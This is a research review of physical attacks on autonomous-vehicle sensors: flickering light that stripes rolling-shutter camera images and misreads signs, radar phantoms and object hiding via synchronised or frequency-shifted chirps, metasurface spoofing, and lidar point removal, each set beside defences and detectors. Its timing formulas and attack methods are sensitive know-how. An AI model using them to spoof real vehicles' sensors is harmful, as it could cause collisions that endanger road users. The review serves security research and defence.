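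These cases show that an attack on a detector can get through tracking and planning, but the researchers chose only three scenes, too few to establish how often it does. The chain of trust that Khan and colleagues describe explains why an error can spread, but doesn't give the probability that it will. To estimate that probability, researchers would have to run many complete drives with and without the attack, let the vehicle's reactions change what its sensors measure next, and count collisions and unnecessary stops.

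How a car responds to a phantom also depends on its driving software. Hallyburton and colleagues wanted to test whether a phantom could make Apollo swerve, but found that Apollo barely took evasive action even when a real car drove straight at it.

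## Light that flickers in step with a camera's shutter (2021 to 2026)

Most cameras, like lidars, measure on a regular schedule, which an attacker can exploit with a flickering lamp or laser. A camera is a passive sensor, so it can't run a challenge-response test. A few stripes across the image can make a neural network miss a pedestrian or mistake a stop sign for a different sign, so the attacker doesn't need to draw a convincing false object.

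### How flicker turns into stripes

A camera with a global shutter exposes all its pixels at once. Many cheaper cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row, usually from top to bottom. Each row starts some tens of microseconds after the previous one, so a full image can take about 1/30 of a second. A light that switches on and off during that time brightens some rows and misses others, leaving horizontal stripes. Videos filmed under dimmed LED lamps often show these stripes.

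Suppose the rows start 20 µs apart and the light is on for 500 µs. Ignoring exposure time, the bright stripe is

500/20 = 25 rows

high, or about 2% of an image with 1,080 rows. In practice, each row collects light for a while, and the next rows start before it has finished, so the flash reaches more of them. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, worked out the height of the stripe, which comes to roughly

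N ≈ (t_exp + t_on)/Δt.

Here t_exp is the exposure time of a row, t_on is how long the light is on, and Δt is the delay between rows. One of their cameras set its exposure to 200 µs on a cloudy day, which would make the stripe in the example 35 rows high. An exposure of 4 ms would make it 225 rows high, with blurred edges because the rows there record only part of the flash. Sharp, narrow stripes therefore require a short exposure. Cameras use short exposures in bright surroundings, where the attacker's light has to be visible against daylight.

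### Stripes at random heights

Köhler and colleagues pointed a flickering laser at eight cameras. Stripes appeared in the images from all seven with a rolling shutter, including a webcam, a phone and several security cameras, but not in those from the eighth, which had a global shutter.

To measure the effect on object detection, the researchers recorded stripe patterns from one security camera in a dark enclosure and overlaid them on driving and surveillance videos. They ran the resulting frames, about 7 million in total, through two learned detectors, SSD and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN. An object counted as hidden if the detector found it in the original frame but drew no box in the altered frame that sufficiently overlapped the same area. The attacker in this study can't see the camera's output, so the stripes fell at random heights.

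The paper's headline figure is that the attack hides up to 75% of objects from SSD, but with the cloudy-day exposure and the longest flashes, the stripes hid up to 90% of objects from SSD and 65% from Faster R-CNN. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones covering the same total area. Köhler and colleagues explain that detectors rely heavily on fine detail such as edges, which narrow stripes disrupt. Because the team copied the stripes into finished videos, the tests left out any reaction by the camera's automatic exposure or focus.

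The stripes were also harder to detect than plain blinding. Köhler and colleagues compared each frame with the one before it, using three standard measures of image similarity, and treated a large enough change as a sign of attack. With the threshold set so that normal video caused no false alarms, one measure caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of stripe attacks. That figure comes from a test with the very short exposure of a sunny day and the longest flashes, which they call the worst-performing scenario for the attack. Longer exposures hid more objects but also changed the image more.

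They also ran complete drives in a simulator, in which the car's reactions changed what its camera recorded next. The lidar studies that replayed recorded scans could not do this. A pedestrian or cyclist crossed the road in front of the car, and the car hit them in this share of runs:

| Scene and detector | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, SSD | 5% | 67% |
| Pedestrian, Faster R-CNN | 5% | 47% |
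| Cyclist, SSD | 15% | 65% |
| Cyclist, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 97% |

Faster R-CNN lost fewer objects in the video tests but did worst in the cyclist scene. The simulated car used its lidar only to locate itself, so only the camera could have detected the cyclist. A car that also used lidar to detect obstacles might have braked in time.

### A steady wrong reading of a traffic sign

Stripes at random heights make a detector's output change from frame to frame, and a vehicle could treat this as a fault. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to produce the same wrong reading over many frames. Their attack, GhostStripe, shines a coloured LED lamp on a traffic sign instead of aiming a laser at the camera. The lamp changes colour so quickly that different rows of the image record the sign in different colours.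 To people, the sign looks ordinarily lit, because the eye blends flashes faster than about 50 to 90 per second into steady light.

*Invisible Perturbations* (2020) had already used flickering LEDs to make a network misclassify single images in a way the attacker chose. In a video, the stripes that the flicker produces also have to stay in place from frame to frame. A camera running at 30 frames per second starts a frame every 33.3 ms. If the lamp repeats its pattern every 33.2 ms, the pattern arrives 0.1 ms earlier in each frame. With 20 µs between rows, the stripes climb 5 rows per frame, or 150 rows per second. The stripes fall on a different part of the sign in each frame, so the network's output keeps changing.

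If the lamp's pattern repeats at exactly the camera's frame rate, the stripes stay in place. The attacker still doesn't know when each frame starts, so he can't choose the stripes' vertical position or predict which wrong sign the network will report. To choose that sign, he has to time the pattern to the start of the frame, which makes the attack fully synchronised. He also has to track the approaching car, because the sign grows and moves in the camera's image.

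Guo and colleagues built two versions of the GhostStripe attack. GhostStripe1 matches the camera's frame rate and tracks the car from the roadside. GhostStripe2 also detects the start of each frame through a sensor attached to the camera's power cable. Someone must install this sensor beforehand, for instance during a repair, which makes the more precise attack much less practical.

They tested both versions on a real road in partly cloudy daylight. A car drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h, with the default main camera from Baidu Apollo's reference hardware behind its windscreen. The camera recorded the sign from distances of 10 to 32 m. A person drove the car, and the researchers ran the video through a sign classifier that they had trained themselves. GhostStripe2 tried to make the classifier report a "priority road" sign, which gives the driver right of way. The average results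 were:

| Attack | Frames misread | Frames with the most common or chosen wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker without matched timing | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 73% to 82% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe2 | At least 89.5% | 82% to 83% |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |

The often-quoted success rates of 94% and 97% come from the best single runs of GhostStripe1 and GhostStripe2. In further tests at up to 30 km/h, speed had no noticeable effect. The ranges in the table cover white-box and black-box attackers. Some signs were harder to attack, and a black-box attacker never succeeded when Guo and colleagues tried GhostStripe1 on a yield sign with a stationary camera.

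Exposure time sets a firmer limit. Given the test camera's optics, a 75 cm high sign 20 m away fills about 150 rows, which start their exposures 30 µs apart. A 1 ms exposure spreads each flash over about 33 extra rows, leaving room for several distinct stripes on the sign. A 4 ms exposure spreads it over about 133, so the colours blend across nearly the whole sign. GhostStripe2 never produced the attacker's chosen reading at 4 ms.

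Guo and colleagues argue that this limit hardly matters, because vehicle cameras usually need exposures below 2 ms to avoid motion blur. Their argument is more convincing by day than at night, when cameras need much longer exposures. But direct sunlight can overwhelm the lamp, so the attack probably works best in moderate daylight, unless the attacker uses a brighter lamp.

In a longer study of the same attack, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that in bright light GhostStripe2 became less effective with distance against signs with reflective sheeting. It also lost much of its effect against a classifier that the attacker had never had access to, while GhostStripe1 lost less. They did not test how a vehicle would respond to a misread sign, because they knew of no public driving software that reads traffic signs as it drives.

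### Commercial cameras and driver-assistance systems

Flickering light can also disturb cameras that combine several exposures into one image. A short exposure captures the bright parts of the scene and a long one the dark parts, and the camera merges them on the assumption that the lighting hasn't changed between them. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with pulsed light. The exposures catch different amounts of it and no longer match, so the merged image can come out much too dark or too bright. The pulses don't have to be timed exactly to the camera.

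Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors in low light at a distance of 2 m. Compared with steady light from the same position, the flickering light cut brightness by at least 80% in half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze home security camera. Several other cameras produced brighter images. One camera that did not merge exposures also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, though it rarely lost 80% or more. Merging therefore can't explain every failure.

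They also tested the comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software, in a parked car with the light 3 m away. The area around a traffic cone became severely darker in 23% of frames. Under attack, OpenPilot's screen no longer showed the planned path or the blocked-path warning, but the researchers could not tell which part of the software had failed. In their simulations, the effect was strong only at night and fell sharply beyond about 10 m, a distance a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds.

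Flashing lights can disrupt object detection even without an attacker. Feldman, Shams and colleagues found that emergency vehicle lights make detectors' confidence scores rise and fall, sometimes below the level needed to report an object. The effect appeared in several detectors and in commercial driver-assistance systems. It is worse in the dark and depends on the flash pattern, the shutter speed and the distance. An attacker may not need flicker, because *Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a laser attack that disrupts object detection without continuous adjustment.

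None of these experiments shows that timed light can make a commercial car brake or steer wrongly on the road. Guo and colleagues used a moving car but tested their own classifier rather than a commercial system, while Domeke and colleagues tested a commercial system in a parked car.

### Changing the camera

A global shutter prevents stripes because all the pixels collect light during the same period. The attacker's light still enters the camera, but it affects the whole frame. Such cameras need extra memory or a more expensive type of sensor, and replacing the cameras in existing vehicles would cost still more. A global shutter may not protect a camera that merges successive exposures, because the light can change between them.

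Guo and colleagues suggest exposing the rows in a random order, similar to timing randomisation in lidar. The 25 bright rows in the earlier example would then scatter over the whole image, so the attacker could no longer draw a chosen pattern on a sign. Shuffling might help less against an attacker who only wants to hide objects, since Köhler and colleagues found that many narrow stripes did more harm than a few wide ones. Neither group tested shuffled rows, which would require new sensors. Varying the start of each frame would also make the stripes jump, but GhostStripe2 could adjust because it detects when each frame starts.

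A vehicle with several cameras can also detect the attack by comparing their images, because stripes designed for one camera usually fail on another with a different lens or exposure. Its software must then select which camera to rely on. Baidu Apollo gives priority to its telephoto camera for traffic lights, but Guo and colleagues found that longer lenses are more vulnerable because the sign fills more rows of the image. A detailed map could also show which sign to expect, but such maps are expensive to maintain and may omit temporary signs at roadworks.

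### Detecting the attack in software

Köhler and colleagues added a small classifier to the first layer of an object detector, where the network responds to simple features such as edges, to detect attack stripes in each frame. The extra computing time was negligible. The classifier labeled 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames correctly, depending on the network. The version with the most false alarms raised 11. At 30 frames per second, that would be at least one false alarm every 11 seconds, so a vehicle would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

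The high accuracy may not carry over to the road. The stripe patterns used for training and testing all came from the same camera, and the researchers pasted them into clean video. Guo and colleagues trained a similar kind of classifier on artificial stripes in 2025. It caught every attack in artificial test images but only 73.8% in images from their road tests. A hand-designed check for colour changes along whole rows caught 95.9% of attacks in the road images, with 1.5% false alarms.

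They combined this test with a second network that tries to remove the stripes. The two programs, together called GhostBuster, take 24 ms per image, fast enough for 30 frames per second. After the repair, the classifier correctly read 70.8% of the signs it had previously misread. But in nearly half of the test drives, it still misread at least 20% of frames.

A simpler approach is to raise an alarm when the reading of a sign keeps changing. Guo and colleagues tried this too, and GhostStripe2 went undetected in 73.3% of runs when the false-alarm rate was below 0.2%. A stricter threshold reduced this to about 30% but raised the false-alarm rate to 5.3%, which is high if each alarm hands control to the driver.

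For cameras that merge exposures, Domeke and colleagues propose comparing the exposures before merging them and discarding any that doesn't match the others. In a simulated night scene with three exposures, their program found the corrupted one in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The typical brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. The manufacturer would have to build this check into the camera, because the vehicle's software normally receives only the merged image.

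## False echoes for automotive radar (2021 to 2026)

Militaries were deceiving radar long before cars carried it. They used decoys in the D-Day operations Taxable and Glimmer, and later built devices that store a radar's pulse and send back delayed copies, making a target appear at the wrong distance. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) traces today's civilian attacks to these methods. However, most car radars send chirps instead of short pulses, and a chirp's steadily rising frequency gives attackers an option they don't have against pulsed lidar.

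### Distance from frequency, speed from phase

The frequency of a chirp climbs at a constant rate S, the slope. An echo from distance d comes back after a time 2d/c, and by then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The difference between the two is the beat frequency:

f_b = 2Sd/c.

The echo from a car 50 m away takes a third of a microsecond to return, so a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond gives a beat frequency of 10 MHz. Changing the beat frequency by 1 MHz changes the car's measured distance by 5 m.

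The radar mixes the outgoing signal with the incoming one and converts each resulting beat frequency into a distance. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) states that car radars filter out beat frequencies above 10 to 20 MHz to keep costs down. With a cut-off at 15 MHz, the radar in the example detects nothing beyond 75 m, and a false chirp that arrives more than half a microsecond late has no effect.

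Speed requires a finer measurement. A car that approaches at 10 m/s comes only 0.2 mm closer in the 20 µs between two chirps, which hardly changes the beat frequency. But at 77 GHz the wavelength is just 3.9 mm, so shortening the round trip by 0.4 mm turns the phase of the echo by about 37°. The radar calculates

v = λ · Δφ / (4πT),

where λ is the wavelength, Δφ is the change in phase from one chirp to the next, and T is the time between chirps. A frame often consists of 256 chirps, and the radar uses all of them to measure speed. It finds the direction of an object by comparing the signals at several antennas.

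Each frame produces a map of signal strength by distance and speed. The radar reports a cell as a detection if its signal is clearly stronger than in the cells around it, then groups neighbouring detections into objects. Both steps follow fixed rules. The car-radar experiments described here tested such rules, or only the measured distance and speed, and not a learned detector.

The radar measures distance and speed separately, so a convincing phantom must fake both. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), roadside attackers who knew the radar's waveform imitated motion by changing the false object's distance over time. Komissarov and Wool argue in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) that a modern radar could detect this, because the speed it measures from the phase wouldn't match the changing distance.

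### Transmitting in step with the chirps

Komissarov and Wool's own attack is synchronised. The attacker drives ahead of the victim, knows its radar's settings and points a transmitter backwards. He uses the first few chirps of a frame to work out when the next ones will start, then transmits false chirps for the rest of the frame. Their timing sets the phantom's distance, and the phase step between them sets its speed. He can send them early, so the phantom can appear nearer than he is. He also has a power advantage, because his signal travels only one way while a real echo travels out and back.

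They tested two scenarios 15 times each. In the first, the car ahead seemed to brake at 10 m/s², and the measured distance fell from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds. In the second, the car seemed to accelerate away at the same rate while it really stayed 60 m ahead. The measured speeds were very close to the planned ones. The distances were less precise because the test radar could separate objects only if they were about 5 m apart, compared with 4 cm for the best car radars.

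Komissarov and Wool tested both scenarios without a car or an antenna. Two software-defined radios, one as victim and one as attacker, exchanged signals through 15 m cables at 1 GHz. The lack of an echo from a real car matters most for the second scenario, because a phantom that speeds away is dangerous only if the victim's radar also loses the real car. They assume that the stronger false signal would drown out the true echo, but their set-up couldn't test this.

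In 2022, *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* moved from cabled tests to over-the-air attacks. It reports creating moving phantom objects, several of them at chosen angles, on automotive radars at 76 to 78 GHz. It also reports using noise to remove real objects from the radar's detections.

### Learning an unknown radar's settings

MadRadar does not assume that the attacker already knows the radar's signal parameters. Hunt and colleagues' system receives the victim's signal, identifies the individual chirps and estimates each one's slope by fitting a straight line. It averages the slope and spacing over many chirps, then predicts when the next frame will begin. This prediction is the hardest step because an error of 20 ns moves the phantom by 3 m. The system needs about six frames, or 0.2 seconds for a radar that sends 33 frames per second.

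The detailed results come from simulation because the physical prototype had limited hardware. Across 200 simulated radars, the average error in the slope was 0.025%. In 95% of cases, the system predicted the next frame accurately enough to place a phantom to within 2 m.

Hunt and colleagues then tried to place phantoms at 100 chosen distances and speeds, and succeeded in more than 90% of frames. Of the successful phantoms, 90% were within 1.28 m of the intended distance on a long-range radar and within 1.09 m on a short-range one. The average error on the short-range radar was larger, at 4.29 m. Fewer than 5% of trials caused most of that error, so some of their phantoms must have been tens of metres off, and a tracker would probably reject such jumps.

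The same system can also hide an object. The radar reports a cell only if its signal is much stronger than the average of its neighbours. Suppose the threshold is ten times that average, and a car's echo is 100 times as strong as the background noise. The radar would normally detect the car easily. But if the attacker raises the surrounding cells to 20 times the noise, the threshold rises to 200 times the noise, and the radar no longer reports the car. The attacker's added signal goes unreported too, because no part of it is much stronger than the rest.

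MadRadar produces this clutter by transmitting a false echo at the car's distance and speed, smeared slightly in both. In simulations with the attacker 75 m away, this sharply reduced the detection of objects beyond about 25 m. It worked less well on nearer objects, probably because their echoes were too strong to mask. The attacker can also make the car seem to move by hiding it and adding a phantom at the same time.

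Hunt and colleagues describe their removal attack as the first on a car radar of this type, although *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* had already reported removing objects with noise. MadRadar adds the ability to remove objects without prior knowledge of the radar's settings. The attacker still has to know the positions and speeds of the victim and the target, and be in the direction where the phantom should appear.

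Hunt and colleagues also argue that current radars wouldn't identify the clutter as false. Interference filters usually check the mixed signal before the radar computes its map, when the false signal looks like an ordinary echo. The smear is visible in the map, and a neural network could be trained to find it, but Hunt and colleagues knew of no commercial radar that does this.

### Reflecting the radar's own chirps

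An attacker can spoof a radar without generating chirps. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and sends it straight back. The attacker does not need to synchronise with the radar, because the returned signal already has the radar's timing.

Unlike a relay attack on lidar, this method can also place a phantom nearer than the attacker. A chirp radar infers the delay from a frequency difference, which the attacker can change. If he raises the frequency of the returned chirp, it comes closer to the frequency that the radar is now transmitting. The beat frequency falls, and the object looks nearer. With the slope from the earlier example, an attacker 50 m away who shifts the signal up by 4 MHz appears at 30 m. (The introduction to *mmSpoof* also says that a positive shift brings the phantom nearer, but its equations use the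 opposite sign.)

The shift also changes the measured speed, because it adds to the phase between one chirp and the next. Vennam and colleagues solve this by using multiples of 1/T, where T is the time between chirps. These shifts add whole turns of phase per chirp, which the radar cannot distinguish from no added phase, so the measured speed stays the same. When T is 20 µs, 1/T is 50 kHz, which moves the phantom by 25 cm. The attacker can therefore set the distance in 25 cm steps and add a much smaller shift to set the speed. A false speed of 10 m/s takes about 5 kHz, which changes the distance by less than 3 cm.

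To calculate the shift, the attacker still needs the radar's slope, start frequency and chirp interval. Vennam and colleagues estimated these from the received signal in 100 tests at 5 to 100 m, with median errors below 0.05% for the slope and 0.02% for the interval.

The researchers attacked a commercial 24 GHz radar outdoors, over the air. In static tests at 30 m, they changed the measured distance alone, the measured speed alone, and both together. They also made a car 35 m away appear at 25, 15 and 5 m, raising the signal strength each time to mimic a real approach. For the moving test, they put the radar on a car, left the attacking device on a tripod, and aimed to add 30 m to the measured distance and 2 m/s to the speed. Over more than 400 measurements, the median error was 1.8% for distance and 2.7% for speed.

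The paper reports these results as "success rates" of 98.2% and 97.3%, but each figure is 100% minus the error. They measure how accurate the false readings were, not how often an attempt worked, so they can't be compared with the success rates of the lidar attacks.

mmSpoof can't change the direction of an object, so the phantom always lies in line with the attacker. Vennam and colleagues add that a high-resolution imaging radar might recognise it as false, because it lacks the shape of a vehicle.

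### Surfaces that imitate a person

In November 2026, Kortz and colleagues used a metasurface, a flat panel of small elements whose reflections can be switched electronically, to deceive Wi-Fi sensing. Wi-Fi sensing software infers what people are doing from the way their bodies alter radio signals. The panel had 256 elements with two states each, so it could form 2²⁵⁶ patterns.

The attacker first records the radio signature of a real event, such as someone waving, and trains a neural network to predict how each pattern of the panel changes the signal at the receiver. The attacker then uses the network to find the pattern that best matches each moment of the recording. Playing these patterns in sequence recreates the signature in an empty room. Kortz and colleagues call the result a "physical deepfake".

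Earlier metasurface attacks imitated only one feature of the signal. RISiren, for example, switched between two patterns to fake the frequency shift of a moving body. This could fool a classifier that uses that shift, but it left an unnatural rectangular pattern in the raw signal. The deepfake reproduces the raw signal, so every feature computed from it also looks right. In the most favourable lab test, where the attacker controlled the transmitter and had to match only one frequency on one antenna link, the error was about 0.02% of the signal's energy, compared with a difference of about 0.008% between repeated measurements of an unchanged room.

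The only learned model that Kortz and colleagues report fooling is a small convolutional network that distinguishes clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. They trained it on genuine recordings, and it labelled 92% of the genuine test recordings correctly. It gave the fakes the intended label at these rates, where guessing would achieve 20%:

| How the attacker learned the panel's effect | Genuine recordings he tried to copy | Fakes |
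|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping antenna in the victim's room | 90.7% | 58.0% |
| Copy of the set-up in another room | 46.7% | 34.0% |

Most of the loss in the second row came before the metasurface was involved. The attacker performed the activities himself in another room, and the network often misclassified even those genuine recordings. The 34% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between test rounds.

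Three published programs that estimate breathing rates were easier to deceive. Kortz and colleagues replayed the signature of a person breathing 10 times a minute, and the programs reported 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2. The paper doesn't describe these programs as learned models. This attack also depended on Wi-Fi devices sending their channel measurements unencrypted, which let the attacker read the same data as the victim.

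These results don't transfer directly to a moving car. The panel worked in the 5 GHz Wi-Fi band, had to be close to the sensing devices, and needed a room in which nothing else changed. Matching more antennas and frequencies at once was harder, and car radars use several antennas and a much wider band. But Kortz and colleagues cite analytical studies in which metasurfaces falsify the angle a radar measures, which mmSpoof can't do.

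### Defences that a reflector passes

Most proposed defences make the radar's signal unpredictable. This hinders an attacker who has to generate matching chirps, but a reflector returns whatever it receives, including any secret variation.

| Defence | Attacker who transmits his own chirps | Attacker who shifts and reflects the radar's chirps |
|---|---|---|
| Random phase for each chirp | Can't control the false speed | Passes, because the reflection keeps the phase |
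| Random frequency hopping | Has trouble synchronising | Passes within the band that his device covers |
| Random pauses, as in PyCRA | Exposed if he keeps transmitting | Passes, because the reflection pauses too |
| Check for a jump in strength after the first chirps | Exposed if he listens first | Passes if he reflects every chirp |
| New slope for every chirp | Can't match the slope in advance | Can't hold a nearer phantom in place |

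Vennam and colleagues argue that mmSpoof defeats BlueFMCW, a radar design that hops randomly in frequency and phase, but they report no test of this. Komissarov and Wool note that the hopping designs had only been simulated by 2021. Kortz and colleagues point out that a radar can hop to frequencies that a metasurface doesn't cover, and the same limit applies to mmSpoof's reflecting device.

Changing the slope works for a different reason. The radar accounts for the slope of each chirp, so a real object stays at the same distance, but a phantom made with a fixed frequency shift moves when the slope changes. In the earlier example, a 4 MHz shift moves the phantom by 20 m at a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, 22 m at 27 and 18 m at 33. If the slope varies between 27 and 33, the phantom smears over 4 m. The attacker can delay the signal instead of shifting its frequency, since a delay adds the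 same distance at every slope, but then he is as limited as a relay attacker against lidar.

To prevent spoofing, a radar has to change its chirp slope faster than the attacker can measure it. Hunt and colleagues report that MadRadar also worked against radars with basic randomisation of their settings. Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that changing the slope with every chirp would defeat mmSpoof, but warn that it would make the radar's processing much more complex.

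Checking signal strength takes fewer resources but is less reliable, because weather and fading can also change the strength. Komissarov and Wool suggest looking for frames that start with a few weak chirps, received while the attacker is still listening, and continue with strong ones. They also recommend comparing the radar with a camera or lidar. This helps least in fog, when the radar may be the only sensor that still works.

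A learned detector could instead look for traces of forgery in the echo. *Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (Chou, Shui and colleagues, 2026) tests one in a simulation where a roadside station tracks passing vehicles by radio and an attacker's metasurface falsifies their speed. The detector condenses the echoes into a few features and classifies them with decision trees. In one test, it reduced 9,600 numbers to 15 and reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the same kind of trees on the raw data. Against a larger metasurface, whose false echo is stronger, it detected 99.1% of attacks and raised a false alarm for 0.42% of genuine vehicles.

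The simulation tracked each vehicle for only 1.5 seconds, so that rate means about one false alarm for every six minutes of tracking. Half of the simulated vehicles were under attack. If one in 10,000 real vehicles were under attack, the station would raise about 42 false alarms for every correct one. The simulated attacker chose false speeds to make the vehicle's path plausible, not to get past this detector.

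## Making real objects disappear from lidar (2022 to 2025)

A removal attack only has to spoil the points that a real car or pedestrian returns, whereas an injection attack has to produce points that a detector accepts as one. Shin's group erased a metal plate with steady light in 2017, but *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) points out that the plate measured about 40 cm across and stayed hidden for less than four seconds. From 2022 on, researchers hid pedestrians and whole cars with pulsed light. At first they timed each pulse to the lidar, but when newer lidars made that impossible, they sent so many pulses that exact timing no longer mattered.

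### Echoes too close to count

Lidars measure poorly at very short range, so most discard any point nearer than a minimum distance. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), Cao's group exploited this filter to hide real objects. The attacker sends a strong pulse that arrives almost as soon as the lidar fires, which puts a false point within a few tens of centimetres of the sensor. The lidar normally keeps only the strongest echo of each shot, so it keeps the false one and drops the real echo from, say, a pedestrian farther away. The filter then deletes the false point because it is too close, so nothing from that shot reaches the point cloud.

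The lidar's firmware, the driver software and the driving system can each apply such a filter, and the attacker benefits from the one with the largest minimum distance. For the VLP-16, Cao's group found an internal limit of 40 cm, while Baidu Apollo by default deletes everything within 90 cm. To produce a point within 90 cm, the false light has to arrive no more than 6 ns after the lidar fires. An attacker 10 m away must therefore predict when the lidar will fire and send the light about 30 ns earlier. The false points don't have to form a shape, because the filter deletes any point below the limit.

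Setting the lidar to report two echoes per shot did not help, because the real echo still went missing when the false one was strong and close enough. Designers can set the software limits to zero, but they usually can't change the firmware limit.

Indoors, the attack removed every point in a slice of the scene up to about 45° wide, or roughly 3,600 points on this 16-row lidar. Outdoors, it removed fewer points as the distance grew to 10 m, and fewer by day than at night. In one outdoor test, a pedestrian walked across the scene 4 m in front of a stationary lidar, and all his points disappeared while he was in the attacked slice.

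Sato and colleagues later rebuilt the attack with better optics and removed more than 6,600 points. In injection tests on the same lidar, they placed over 6,500 false points from 10 m away in daylight. The losses that Cao's group saw with distance and sunlight therefore probably came from its equipment.

### Detectors and cameras when points go missing

To test detectors, Cao's group took 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI and deleted wider and wider slices of points around each. Removing every point required a slice of 8° for pedestrians and 24° for vehicles, but PointPillars' confidence fell below its threshold at 2° and 6°, and Apollo's at 3° and 15°.

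They also ran three systems that combine lidar with a camera. The camera images were unaltered, but detection rates still collapsed:

| Fusion system | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, 4° removed | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, 15° removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 8% |
| AVOD | 80% | 4% | 82% | 6% |
| Autoware | 63% | 4% | 44% | 1% |

Autoware, an open-source driving system, confirms an obstacle only if the camera and lidar detections overlap by at least half. A rule like this helps against ordinary phantoms, but it lets an attacker hide a pedestrian from the whole system by hiding him from just one sensor. It would be harder to hide objects from a vehicle that braked for anything either sensor reported, but an attacker could more easily stop that vehicle with a phantom.

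In a simulator, Apollo drove at up to 32 km/h towards a pedestrian or a stopped car. It could hit the obstacle even if the attack hid it for only 40% of the drive. If an obstacle reappears at distance d, a car with speed v and deceleration a can stop in time only if

d > v²/(2a).

The paper prints this inequality backwards. At 32 km/h, braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 6.6 m to stop. The simulation assumed that every point in the slice disappeared.

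On a real car driving at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m away, the attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time.

CARLO and similar consistency checks test objects that a detector has already reported, so they can't find one that the detector missed. But this attack leaves an empty slice in the point cloud, so Cao's group wrote a simple program that looks for gaps wider than 1°. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, with false alarms in 0.02% of KITTI scans. At ten scans per second, that is about one false alarm every eight minutes.

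A year later, Jin and colleagues used synchronised laser pulses both to inject and to hide objects in an attack called PLA-LiDAR. Sato and colleagues report that it injected up to 4,200 points and was tested on two lidars. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues add that it worked at up to 15 m. The attack's only moving target was a vehicle driving parallel to the attacker at the same speed, while someone aimed the laser by hand.

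### What newer lidars prevent

Most earlier studies had attacked only one lidar model, the VLP-16 from 2016. For a study presented in 2024, Sato and colleagues collected nine lidars and compared seven in detail, two first-generation models and five newer ones.

On the VLP-16, their improved spoofer could inject more than 6,000 points across 80° and draw text, a person or a car. Individual points were off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between scans. The points were dense and precise enough to draw a complete car close ahead.

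But the attacker couldn't inject a pattern of his choice into any of the other six lidars. The VLP-32c, also a first-generation model, fires two lasers at once. A false pulse gives both points the same distance, so the attacker can't place them separately. Four of the five newer models use timing randomisation, and the fifth, Hesai's XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. Either feature stops the attacker from preparing the right pulse for the next shot. The XT32 can also measure down to zero distance, so it has no minimum distance for the 2022 removal attack to exploit.

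Manufacturers added these features to keep lidars from interfering with one another, and the amount of randomisation varies widely. The random timing of RoboSense's Helios has a standard deviation equivalent to just 1.5 m of distance. On Livox's Horizon, a predicted point can be off by up to 45 m.

The researchers simulated the effect on five detectors trained on KITTI to see whether scattered points could still pass for a car. Spoofing a false car succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts without randomisation, but the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34% with it, depending on the detector.

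The training data made an even larger difference. A version of PointPillars trained on nuScenes detected the scattered car every time, while Apollo's version detected it in 10% of attempts on average. Any overlap between the reported box and the target counted as success, so some detections may have been due to chance. The nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as ten points, which made it easy to fool with false points but also made real cars harder to hide from it.

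### Removal without timing

Sato's group found that an attacker can remove objects without predicting when the lidar will fire. The attacker sends strong pulses much more often than the lidar fires, so that at least one falls into every receive window. If the pulses arrive a time T apart, the first one after each shot comes at a random moment between 0 and T, so the false point lands at a random distance between 0 and cT/2. With pulses 400 ns apart, that distance would be anywhere up to 60 m.

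The points from a car then scatter along the lidar's lines of sight, and the car's shape dissolves into noise. Timing randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the lidar will fire each shot. The results for the seven lidars were:

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 8,778 |
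| Helios | Timing randomisation | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | About 19,200 |
| RealSense L515 | Timing randomisation | About 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 |

The attack worked on three of the five newer models. The OS1-32 did well because it uses an unusual laser wavelength, and the researchers could not buy a strong enough laser at that wavelength. This protection may not last if the wavelength becomes more common. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength, but it has no filter to keep out other light, so the attack worked on it.

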